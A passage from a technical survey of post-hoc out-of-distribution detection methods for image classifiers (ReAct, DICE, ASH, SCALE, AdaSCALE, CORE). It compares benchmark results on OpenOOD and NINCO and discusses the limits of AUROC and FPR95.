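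At the best setting, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Djurisic and colleagues put the fall at 2.4 points, because they give a starting accuracy of 76.13%, while Xu and colleagues report a fall of only 0.6 points on the same kind of network. Sun and colleagues point out that a deployed system can avoid this loss by using the clipped activations to decide whether to accept an image and the original ones to label it. This requires a second pass through the last layer, which adds little computation.

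ReAct helped other scores less. On ImageNet, it lowered MSP's FPR95 from 67.0% to 58.3% and ODIN's from 56.5% to 44.1%.

### Why large activations might give unfamiliar images away

The method came from a plot of each unit's average activation. The averages were nearly the same across units for familiar ImageNet photographs, but they varied widely for unfamiliar images, with very high values in a few units. Sun and colleagues argue that these few units inflate the logits and make the network overconfident, and that capping activations reduces them more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

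To show this mathematically, they model a familiar activation as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero. The average amount that a cap removes is then

σ φ((c − μ)/σ) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the cap removes 0.04 on average. Doubling σ raises this to 0.20. Unfamiliar activations get a similar distribution with a longer upper tail. With σ back at 0.5 and a moderate skew, the cap removes 0.14.

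The next step, from activations to logits, is less secure. A smaller activation lowers a logit only if its weight is positive, so Sun and colleagues assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. They say that adding a constant to all the weights can ensure this. Doing so leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the energy score, so the argument applies to a modified network. They report that the modification helps detection, and that ReAct also works without it.

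Sun and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of where the large activations come from. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using averages collected during training. Those averages are wrong for unfamiliar images. When they replaced them with averages from a batch of unfamiliar images, the activations looked ordinary, and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. This isn't practical, because it requires already knowing which images are unfamiliar. Mismatched batch normalization averages can't be the whole explanation, because networks with two other kinds of normalization showed similarly erratic activations. ReAct improved detection on those networks as well.

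### Removing weights

DICE reduced the mean FPR95 on the same ImageNet test to 34.75%, slightly worse than ReAct. Combining the two reduced it to 27.25%. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, ReAct reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 68.5% to only 62.3%, while DICE reduced it to 49.7%.

DICE's advantage depends on which weights it removes. Sun and Li removed 70% of the ImageNet network's last-layer weights in several ways. Removing them at random raised the FPR95 to 76.3%, and removing those closest to zero gave 52.8%. The second method keeps large negative weights, which DICE tends to remove because their average contributions are negative. Most of the benefit came from removing the lowest-contributing 10% of weights, which reduced the FPR95 from 58.4% to 40.3%.

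Sun and Li attribute the gain to lower variance. A logit is a sum of contributions, and if these are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances. Removing a noisy contribution therefore narrows the spread of logits for unfamiliar images. This would help little if it also brought the averages for familiar and unfamiliar images closer together, but Sun and Li found that the gap between the average top logits of the two groups on CIFAR-100 grew from 6.7 with all the weights to 7.9 after removing 90% of them.

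The loss of accuracy is similar to ReAct's. At the recommended setting for ImageNet, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 73.8%. Removing 99% of the weights reduced it to 63.3% and made detection worse than removing none. As with ReAct, a system can still use the original weights to predict the label.

### Is it the pruning or the scaling?

Djurisic and colleagues found that setting 90% of the penultimate activations to zero only reduced the ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 74.98%. On the four test sets used for ReAct, ASH-B and ASH-S reduced the mean FPR95 to 22.7% and 22.8%, respectively. ASH-S did especially well on Textures, with an FPR95 of 11.9%, but did worse than ReAct on both scene collections.

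When Djurisic and colleagues replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10, the FPR95 was 45.4%, still better than that of the unedited energy score. A good part of the signal must therefore come from which units are most active, whatever their exact values. The researchers had no firm explanation and invited others to find one.

Xu and colleagues answered that the scaling does the work and the pruning does harm. They assume that activations follow normal distributions with negative values set to zero, and that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for familiar images:

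μ_ID/σ_ID > μ_OOD/σ_OOD

When the mean is large compared with the spread, an image's activations are fairly similar to one another, so the top 15% make up a smaller share of the total. Q_p/Q is then lower for familiar images and r is higher. Pruning removes a larger share of a familiar image's activation, while scaling multiplies it by a larger factor. This happens in the six-unit example.

For an input with a clear top class, the energy score after SCALE is roughly exp(r) times the largest logit. The score therefore combines the size of that logit with the evenness of the activations, which r measures. Temperature scaling uses the same factor for every image, so it adds no information about evenness.

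On the ImageNet benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, SCALE had higher AUROCs than the other methods Xu and colleagues compared:

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH-S | 79.6% | 96.5% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% |

Removing the pruning step helped a little on near-OOD images and made almost no difference on the others. Detection improved as the percentile rose to 85 and worsened above that.

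SCALE also left accuracy at 76.18%. Xu and colleagues say this is guaranteed, because multiplying all the activations by one number preserves the order of the logits. The order could change, since SCALE does not multiply the constants b that the last layer adds, but the effect was evidently too small to matter here.

The evidence that pruning hurts is weak, since other experiments found that it helps. In the original ASH experiments, pruning alone raised the mean AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 86.2% to 89.0%. Guglielmo and Masana also found an improvement, from 84.0% to 85.4%, on the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used. Scaling clearly helps more than pruning on this network.

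### Testing the explanation

The benchmark's four main set-ups are a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-200, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Guglielmo and Masana found that the condition on means and standard deviations fails in three of them. Over a wide range of percentiles, pruning should separate the two groups better than scaling in those three set-ups.

They also sorted each image's activations by size and compared the averages. On ImageNet, unfamiliar images had larger top activations than familiar ones, as the ReAct argument requires. In all three ResNet-18 set-ups, unfamiliar images mostly had smaller top activations. ImageNet with ResNet-50, the set-up much of this research relies on, is therefore probably the exception where the condition holds.

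The consequences were uneven. The AUROCs on the three ResNet-18 networks were:

| Training data | Energy score | Pruning alone (ASH-P) | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 90.3% |

SCALE did badly on CIFAR-10, as the failed condition would suggest, but it beat both the energy score and pruning in the other two cases. Guglielmo and Masana used the best percentile for each method, and SCALE's may have fallen in the range where scaling still helps. Either way, the condition doesn't reliably predict whether SCALE will work.

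Even the CIFAR-10 result does not always hold. In *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), SCALE raised the AUROC of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 96.2%. That test used six far-OOD datasets, while the benchmark includes CIFAR-100 and other images similar to CIFAR-10. The network was also trained separately, and the training recipe can change how these methods behave.

### Networks with negative activations

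ResNets apply a ReLU before the penultimate layer, so none of their activations are negative. Many newer networks don't. Guglielmo and Masana list ten top-performing ImageNet models, eight of which can produce negative penultimate activations. They compared the methods on several such networks, all trained on ImageNet, again choosing the best settings for each method. ConvNeXt-B is a recent convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

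| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.03% | 76.76% | 59.36% | 72.35% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 84.27% | 80.85% | 79.12% |
| DICE | 83.80% | 43.32% | 58.10% | 75.53% |
| ASH-P | 85.44% | 63.24% | 16.89% | 22.32% |
| ASH-S | 89.68% | 56.18% | 26.86% | 22.68% |
| SCALE | 90.42% | 59.05% | 65.22% | 68.64% |

SCALE was the best of these methods on ResNet-50 but did worse than the plain energy score on ViT-B/16. ASH-S's AUROC fell from 89.68% on ResNet-50 to 22.68% on ViT-B/16, where it usually ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

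Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failures of ASH-S and SCALE to the factor r, the sum of all activations (Q) divided by the sum of those above a percentile (Q_p). Without negative activations, Q_p can't exceed Q, so r is at least 1 and measures how evenly the activations are spread. Negative activations can cancel positive ones in Q. For example, if the activations are (3, 1, −1, −2) and the first two are above the percentile, Q is 1 and Q_p is 4, so r is 0.25. Changing the last two to −2 and −3 makes Q −1 and r −0.25. The top activations are the same, but SCALE's multiplier, e^r, falls from 1.28 to 0.78, so SCALE now shrinks the vector.

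This explains SCALE's trouble but not the collapse of ASH. ASH-P doesn't use r, yet it scored 22.32% on ViT-B/16, practically the same as ASH-S. Pruning is the more likely cause. In a ResNet, the smallest activations are zeros and near-zeros, which contribute little to any logit. In a network with negative activations, the smallest ones are the most negative and can be large in magnitude, so ASH deletes a strong part of the signal and keeps values near zero.

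ReAct was more robust in this comparison, perhaps because it changes only the highest values. But when Regmi (2026) tested ReAct on eight ImageNet networks in *AdaSCALE*, it lowered the far-OOD AUROC of a RegNet from 93.8% to 86.2%. RegNets use ReLUs, so negative activations can't explain the drop.

### Repairing the scaling factor

Setting negative activations to zero before computing r brings it back to at least 1. Logit scaling (LTS), a later method from Djurisic and colleagues, does this and then multiplies the logits instead of the activations. This keeps the order of the logits, and so the label, unchanged, but LTS still needs a percentile. In Regmi's tests on ViT-B/16, LTS had a far-OOD AUROC of 84.4%, compared with 72.3% for SCALE and 76.3% for the energy score. On Swin-B, another transformer, LTS reached only 44.8%.

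Absolute-value scaling would instead repair r by summing the activations' absolute values. For (3, 1, −1, −2), the absolute values sum to 7 and the two largest sum to 5, so r is 7/5 = 1.4. Large negative activations then count as much as large positive ones, which makes sense only if the network uses both to represent features. This version also requires choosing a percentile.

AdaSCALE makes the percentile depend on the image. Regmi observed that when an image changes slightly, the largest activations shift more if the image is unfamiliar. The method works as follows:

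1. Change 5% of the image's pixel values slightly, choosing those with the least influence on the prediction, and run the network again.
2. Add up the changes in the top 1% of activations, multiply by 10, and add the sum of the top 5% of activations in the altered image. The second term keeps the first from dominating.
3. Find the share F of familiar validation images whose total is no higher than this one.
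4. Set the percentile to p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min).

An image whose activations shift a lot gets a high F, a low percentile and therefore a small multiplier. If the percentile limits are 60 and 90, an image with F = 0.1 gets a percentile of 87, and one with F = 0.9 gets 63.

AdaSCALE had an average AUROC of 80.5% on near-OOD images and 92.7% on far-OOD images across the eight networks, compared with 70.4% and 84.1% for SCALE. It did better than SCALE on all eight, including the transformers. The shift in activations is a weak detector by itself, with a near-OOD AUROC of 72.3% on a ResNet-50.

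AdaSCALE has more settings than any earlier method. Regmi chose the five that control the perturbation and the sums on a ResNet-50 and reused them for every other network, but tuned the two percentile limits for each network. Fixing the lower limit at 60 and tuning only the upper one lowered AUROC on ImageNet by less than a point. Step 3 can work with as few as ten familiar images. AdaSCALE takes about 2.9 times as long as SCALE, or 1.6 times if it picks the pixels at random, which works about as well.

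### Replacing the activations

Ranked activation shift, by Guglielmo and Masana, replaces a new image's activations with values from a reference profile and uses no percentile. To build the profile, it sorts the activations of each familiar image, then averages across images at each rank. The new image's largest activation is replaced with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If the profile is (3, 1, 0.5), the vector (0, 5, 1) becomes (0.5, 3, 1).

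Every edited vector contains the same numbers in a different order, so they all have the same length and the score depends only on how the image ranks the units. The method therefore doesn't depend on the sign of the activations. It also discards any information in their sizes, which may be why its AUROC reached only 86.6% on ResNet-50, almost four points below SCALE. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, it did better than every method in the table above, with AUROCs of 84.9% and 81.5%.

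Guglielmo and Masana's claim that ranked activation shift beat the other editing methods in all but one of eight set-ups is true for FPR95, but by AUROC it led in five. In their comparison with AdaSCALE, one of the two AdaSCALE variants had the higher AUROC in seven of the eight. The exception was CIFAR-10, where ranked activation shift had 90.2% and the AdaSCALE variants had 86.7% and 77.8%, both below the energy score's 90.0%.

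They also tried lowering only the activations above the profile, as ReAct does in effect, and raising only those below it. On ImageNet, each change alone improved the energy score's AUROC by about two points, and both together improved it by 2.9. The gain came mostly from a narrower spread of scores within each group. On CIFAR-10, the full method gained only 0.2 points on average, and on SVHN's house numbers AUROC fell by three points.

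The method needs a sample of familiar, unlabeled images, which may come from outside the training set. It requires no tuning, keeps accuracy within about 0.2 points of the original, and takes about 6% longer to run than the energy score alone.

### Adding what pooling discards

Catalyst leaves the activations alone and multiplies the score. In a convolutional network, each penultimate activation is the average of a small grid of numbers that covers the image. Hassan and colleagues argue that averaging discards useful information, such as the highest value in the grid or how much the values vary. They take one such statistic, sᵢ, for each of the n grids, cap it at c and add up the results:

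γ = Σᵢ min(sᵢ, c)

The new score is γ times the original one, which can be the energy score with or without ReAct.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, multiplying the energy score by a γ computed from the highest values reduced the mean FPR95 from 57.5% to 29.9%. But a γ computed from the ordinary averages, which are the penultimate activations, did slightly better, at 28.4%. So on this network the gain comes from using the total activation as a second signal, not from the information that averaging discards. The case for using the discarded information is stronger on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the FPR95 was 16.6% with the highest values and 24.9% with the averages.

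Adding ReAct gave the best results. On the ResNet-50, the combination with averages had an FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. Hassan and colleagues report a relative improvement of 22.25%; the absolute difference is about five percentage points. The user still has to choose a statistic, a cap and any settings of the underlying method.

Hassan and colleagues ran their main ImageNet tests on two ResNets, a MobileNet and a DenseNet, so these results don't show how well Catalyst works on transformers. If γ is computed from averages, negative activations could cancel positive ones, much as they do in r. Catalyst also improved detection only marginally when the network had to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Hassan and colleagues think the two datasets' penultimate representations are too similar for γ to separate.

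## How are these scores compared, and which ranks best?

SCALE did best on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but did worse than the plain energy score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so the ranking depends on the experiment. Researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset, test it on unfamiliar images from a few other datasets, and report an AUROC and an FPR95 for each. Their choices of datasets, settings and measures can favour one score over another.

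### Choosing the unfamiliar images

No collection of images can represent everything outside a classifier's classes. Zhang and colleagues compared the experiments in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of out-of-distribution test datasets, so the averages reported in two papers often cover different images. Most of the datasets were far-OOD, meaning very different from the known classes, which makes a score look better than it would on new classes that resemble the known ones.

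Open-set recognition tests often split the classes of a single dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unfamiliar. All the photographs then have a similar style, so a detector can't rely on differences in resolution or source. The drawback is that these tests contain very few classes.

When the unfamiliar images do come from elsewhere, the way they were prepared can make them easier to detect. The best-known case is the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues excluded. Xu and colleagues used them to test SCALE on the CIFAR datasets, and Hassan and colleagues still included them in 2026. The resizing artefacts don't make detection trivial for every score. On the two CIFAR-100 networks in the Catalyst experiments, MSP's AUROC for resized LSUN was only 73% and 72%, slightly below its results for Places365. The more serious concern is that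 a score that does well on these images may be responding to the resizing rather than the content.

Tuning a method's settings on the unfamiliar test images, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN, overstates its performance. It also biases comparisons towards methods with more settings, because MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score have nothing to tune in their basic forms, while ReAct, ASH and SCALE each need a percentile. Information about the test set can also leak less obviously, through the training data. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the unfamiliar training images and the unfamiliar test images, so methods that trained on those images had already seen some of the classes they were supposed to detect as new.

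### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 sets these choices for four sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. The near and far groups for CIFAR-10 are the ones described earlier. CIFAR-100 has the same groups, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD dataset. The two CIFAR datasets come from the same larger collection, so their images differ little in style. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with the known classes.

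The two ImageNet benchmarks also use the same near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and the same far-OOD datasets. Two other benchmarks test full-spectrum detection.

For tuning, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 familiar images on the CIFAR benchmarks and 5,000 on ImageNet-1K. They pair these with unfamiliar validation images whose classes don't appear in the unfamiliar test sets, and keep the setting with the highest AUROC. This is much fairer than tuning on the test images, but it still gives some help that a deployed system would lack. The unfamiliar validation images come from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones, and the tests include other images from the same two collections.

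The benchmark also standardises the networks. Zhang and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used publicly available networks and compared the ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They plan a second version covering object detection, image segmentation and language. Guglielmo and Masana still used version 1.5 in 2026.

### The ranking

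The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The SCALE figures come from Xu and colleagues, who followed the benchmark's rules on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
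| MaxLogit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| SCALE | – | – | 81.4% | 96.5% |

On ImageNet, the three methods that edit activations rank highest, and SCALE is first on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Most of the progress has been on far-OOD images, where SCALE beats MSP by 11.3 points, compared with 5.3 on near-OOD images. ReAct beats MSP by 8.4 points on far-OOD images but only 1.4 on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

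On CIFAR-10, MSP has the highest near-OOD figure, and ASH has the lowest figures for both near and far OOD. MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score are too close to rank. They differ by about half a point in each group, while their standard deviations across the three training runs range from 0.25 to 0.92 points. ASH trails all three by more than 12 points, far more than this variation. SCALE has no separate near and far figures on this network, but Guglielmo and Masana reported an overall average of 85.2%, between ASH's 77.4% and the energy score's 90.0%.

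A different test on CIFAR-10 gives nearly the opposite ranking. With a DenseNet and six unfamiliar datasets, Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.3% for SCALE, 96.6% for ASH-S and 92.5% for MSP. Three of the six datasets are also in the benchmark's far-OOD group, and the others include resized LSUN. Because both the network and the mix of unfamiliar images changed, the comparison doesn't show which one changed the ranking. Calling a score the best on CIFAR-10 therefore means little without naming the network and the unfamiliar datasets. Regmi tested AdaSCALE on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 datasets with two larger networks and measured a far-OOD FPR95 of 33.1%, only about 1.4 points better than MSP's.

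Distance-based scores show a similar reversal. KNN, which measures how far an image's penultimate-layer activations lie from those of the nearest training images, had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%. On ImageNet it reached 71.1%, almost five points below MSP.

The choice of network matters on ImageNet too. ASH and ReAct, the two strongest methods on the ResNet-50 in the original benchmark, did much worse on the transformers. In an early snapshot of the online leaderboard by Zhang and colleagues, the top near-OOD entry was ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with extra image alterations, at 82.2%, followed by a version of the Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16, at 80.1%. Each entry combines a network with a score, so a high rank isn't evidence for the score alone. SCALE is a well-supported choice for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the benchmark gives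 no reason to expect the same ranking on other networks.

### Known objects among the unfamiliar images

Many of the supposedly unfamiliar images in ImageNet tests actually show ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of 12 test sets. Leaving out unclear cases, they counted the images that contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. These are some of their results:

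| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes themselves overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an object from a known class appears by chance, such as a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes.

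A detector can score worse on these images because its classifier correctly recognised something in them. One photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet class, and a vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough for the detector to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the same photograph a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

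OpenOOD uses two of the more contaminated sets, SSB-hard and Textures. Suppose a detector scored every truly unfamiliar image in SSB-hard below every familiar image, but scored the 41.6% of SSB-hard images that contain known objects the same way as familiar ones. Its AUROC would be 58.4% plus half of 41.6%, or 79.2%. A modest near-OOD AUROC may therefore partly reflect mislabeled test images.

FPR95 has a similar problem. On Places, which Sun and colleagues used to test ReAct, a detector that accepted 95% of the Places images containing known objects would have an FPR95 of at least 57%. It would have to reject more of those images to score lower, so a lower FPR95 doesn't always mean a better detector.

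Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contaminated images by removing them and retesting a vision transformer. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning the data improved both methods' measured performance and widened the gap between them.

They then built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", by choosing 64 new classes and inspecting every image themselves. They removed any image in which a known object was, or might be, even partly visible. They also interpreted ImageNet's class names broadly. For instance, they did not count Sumatran orangutans as unfamiliar, because one of the names for ImageNet's orangutan class covers them, even though the class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species.

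Some rankings changed on NINCO. For one vision transformer, ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the penultimate activations are, was the best method on the older test sets. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance was best, and the relative Mahalanobis variant rose from sixth to second. Among networks scored with MSP, a ConvNeXt-B overtook the vision transformers that had led on the older sets. NINCO's classes also differ from those in the older sets, so cleaning may not explain all of these changes.

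No score covered here was consistently best on NINCO, either. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over the 64 new classes, with familiar images as the positive class.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score | Energy score with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 74.3% | 77.9% | 97.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 89.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 51.9% | 37.8% | 36.9% | 38.5% |

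MSP was the best of the four on the two convolutional networks and the worst on the transformer. ReAct was almost useless on this ResNet-50, although it helped on the one in OpenOOD. The two ResNet-50s have different weights. This one classifies 80.4% of ImageNet images correctly, and the one in OpenOOD classifies 76.2%.

An average over classes can also hide serious failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best combination, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 27.5% of unfamiliar images on average, but 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which resemble bagels. They also tested artificial images that any detector should reject, including plain black, white and grey images that a broken or covered camera could easily produce. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis distance accepted all of these plain images,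 while MSP rejected them all.

NINCO is fairly small. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-curated set with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### The limits of the measures

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many impractical ones. Half the width of the ROC curve covers thresholds at which the detector accepts more than half of the unfamiliar inputs, so a detector can raise its AUROC there without improving at any practical threshold.

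In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) also object that researchers usually treat each pair of familiar and unfamiliar datasets as a separate problem. The best threshold can therefore differ from one pair to the next, whereas a deployed system has to use one threshold for everything it receives.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 99.1% for Tiny ImageNet, 97.9% for LSUN and 89.9% for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images, 11.4% of LSUN images and 50.9% of SVHN images. A stricter threshold, chosen using CIFAR-100 as a validation set, reduced the SVHN figure to 17.0% but rejected 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Neither threshold worked well for SVHN,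 despite its AUROC of nearly 90%.

FPR95 describes a single threshold, but a 5% rejection rate for familiar inputs may be too high for one system and needlessly low for another. A company could set the same threshold in practice if familiar images are the positive class, because the threshold then depends only on them. When unfamiliar images are the positive class, the threshold changes with each test set and can't be found without those images.

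Xu and colleagues report that SCALE, the highest-ranked score in the table, has a near-OOD FPR95 of 59.8% on ImageNet, compared with 65.7% for MSP. These figures are ambiguous because they describe familiar images as the positive class, while the benchmark they follow uses the opposite convention. SCALE makes many errors under either convention. It either accepts about 60% of unfamiliar images while rejecting 5% of familiar ones, or rejects about 60% of familiar images in order to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

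Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an additional measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores that run from 0 to 1. They plot the rates of the two kinds of error against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. With higher scores meaning more familiar, this simplifies to

AUTC = (1 − (mean familiar score − mean unfamiliar score)) / 2

A perfect detector, which scores every familiar input 1 and every unfamiliar input 0, has an AUTC of 0. A detector with the same average score for both groups has an AUTC of 0.5. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images, which gives an AUTC of about 0.41. Its AUROC for the same pair was 86%.

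AUTC improves when the gap between the two groups' scores is wide, which can make the exact choice of threshold matter less. But rescaling the scores changes AUTC, even if an adjusted threshold could still give every image the same decision. At the temperature of 1,000 usually used for ODIN, all the top probabilities in a ten-class network are close to 0.1, so ODIN's AUTC would be close to 0.5 however well it ranked the images. MaxLogit and the energy score have no fixed range, so their AUTC depends on how the researcher converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend also reporting both error rates at one threshold, chosen without the test images.

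None of these measures takes into account how common unfamiliar inputs are. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can be misleading when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are not equally common. Precision, the share of rejected inputs that are unfamiliar, does depend on the mixture. Some papers report AUPR, which summarises precision across thresholds, but it uses the mixture in the test data. OpenOOD has 45,000 familiar ImageNet images, 49,000 unfamiliar images in SSB-hard and 5,879 in NINCO, and neither mixture is based on what a real system receives. With unfamiliar images as the positive class, random guessing would give an AUPR of about 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO.

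### A test on apple leaves

The standard benchmarks mostly use classifiers with varied everyday classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* reports tests on a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The network started from ImageNet weights and reached 93.4% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each class equal weight. The unfamiliar images showed cars, textures and flowers. The table gives the AUROCs of two post-hoc scores and two methods that retrain the network.

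| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Energy score after training on other unfamiliar images | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

MSP and the energy score were no better than guessing on cars, which look nothing like leaves, and apparently worse than guessing on flowers. MSP's FPR95 was 100% on both datasets. The energy score gained 3.4 points over MSP on cars and almost nothing on textures, and lost about a point on flowers, though the paper describes it as a meaningful improvement. The paper's text and table also disagree about flowers. The text gives MSP's AUROC as 58%, which would still be poor, but this is roughly 100% minus the table's figure, so one of the two probably has the score's direction reversed.

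For most of the methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, although cars, as the far-OOD case, should have been easier. So how different two images look to a person doesn't reliably predict how well these scores will separate them.

The distance from each image's penultimate-layer activations to those of its five nearest training images did separate leaves from flowers, with an AUROC of 81% and no retraining. The study didn't test ReAct, ASH or SCALE, so it doesn't show whether editing those activations would have helped.

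## When do the scores fail on inputs close to the training data?

A detector can make two opposite errors on inputs close to the training data. It may accept an image of an unknown class because the image closely resembles a known class, or reject a photograph of a known class because fog or a different camera makes it look unusual. Adjusting the threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

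### Holding out twenty classes

In the original ODIN experiments, Liang and colleagues tested for the first error by randomly splitting CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 unfamiliar classes for testing. The two groups of photographs had the same source, size and style, and differed only in what they showed. The table gives results for MSP, then ODIN, on networks trained on the 80 classes.

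| Network | Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 20 held-out classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 84.4% → 46.3% | 76.8% → 91.7% |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 72.9% → 22.7% | 83.4% → 96.2% |
| Wide ResNet | 20 held-out classes | 80.4% → 78.3% | 79.2% → 80.4% |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 81.0% → 48.8% | 77.1% → 89.2% |

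With MSP, the held-out classes were about as hard to detect as the resized TinyImageNet images. ODIN cut the FPR95 by 38 points on the resized images with the DenseNet, but by only three on the held-out classes. Much of ODIN's advantage therefore seems to depend on differences between the datasets other than their classes, such as the resizing artefacts described earlier.

Liang and colleagues also measured the distance between the datasets using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of two images from the same dataset with that of two images from different datasets. The discrepancy was much smaller between the 80 classes and the 20 than between any other pair, and ODIN tended to do worse when the discrepancy was smaller.

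### What the logits leave out

Training rewards only features that separate the known classes. The network may therefore never compute a feature that would reveal that an image shows something new, or it may compute the feature but give it no weight in the last layer. *CORE* proposes a way to recover evidence lost in the last layer.

Suppose a network has four penultimate activations and two classes, cat and truck, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 0, 0) for truck. A photograph of a cat produces the activations (6, 0, 2, 0), and one of a fox produces (6, 0, 0, 2). Both photographs have the logits (6, 0), so no score based only on the logits can separate them, although their activations differ.

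CORE splits the activation vector **a** into a part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector **w** and a remainder perpendicular to it:

**a**∥ = (**a** · **w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**, and **a**⊥ = **a** − **a**∥

Here the parallel part is (6, 0, 0, 0) for both animals. The remainder is (0, 0, 2, 0) for the cat and (0, 0, 0, 2) for the fox. CORE averages the remainders of each class's training images to find a typical direction for the class. It then takes the cosine C of the angle between a new image's remainder and the typical direction for the image's predicted class. If the typical direction for cats is (0, 0, 1, 0), C is 1 for the cat and 0 for the fox.

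The final score adds this cosine to the energy score E, after putting both on the same scale:

S(x) = (E − m_E)/s_E + (C − m_C)/s_C

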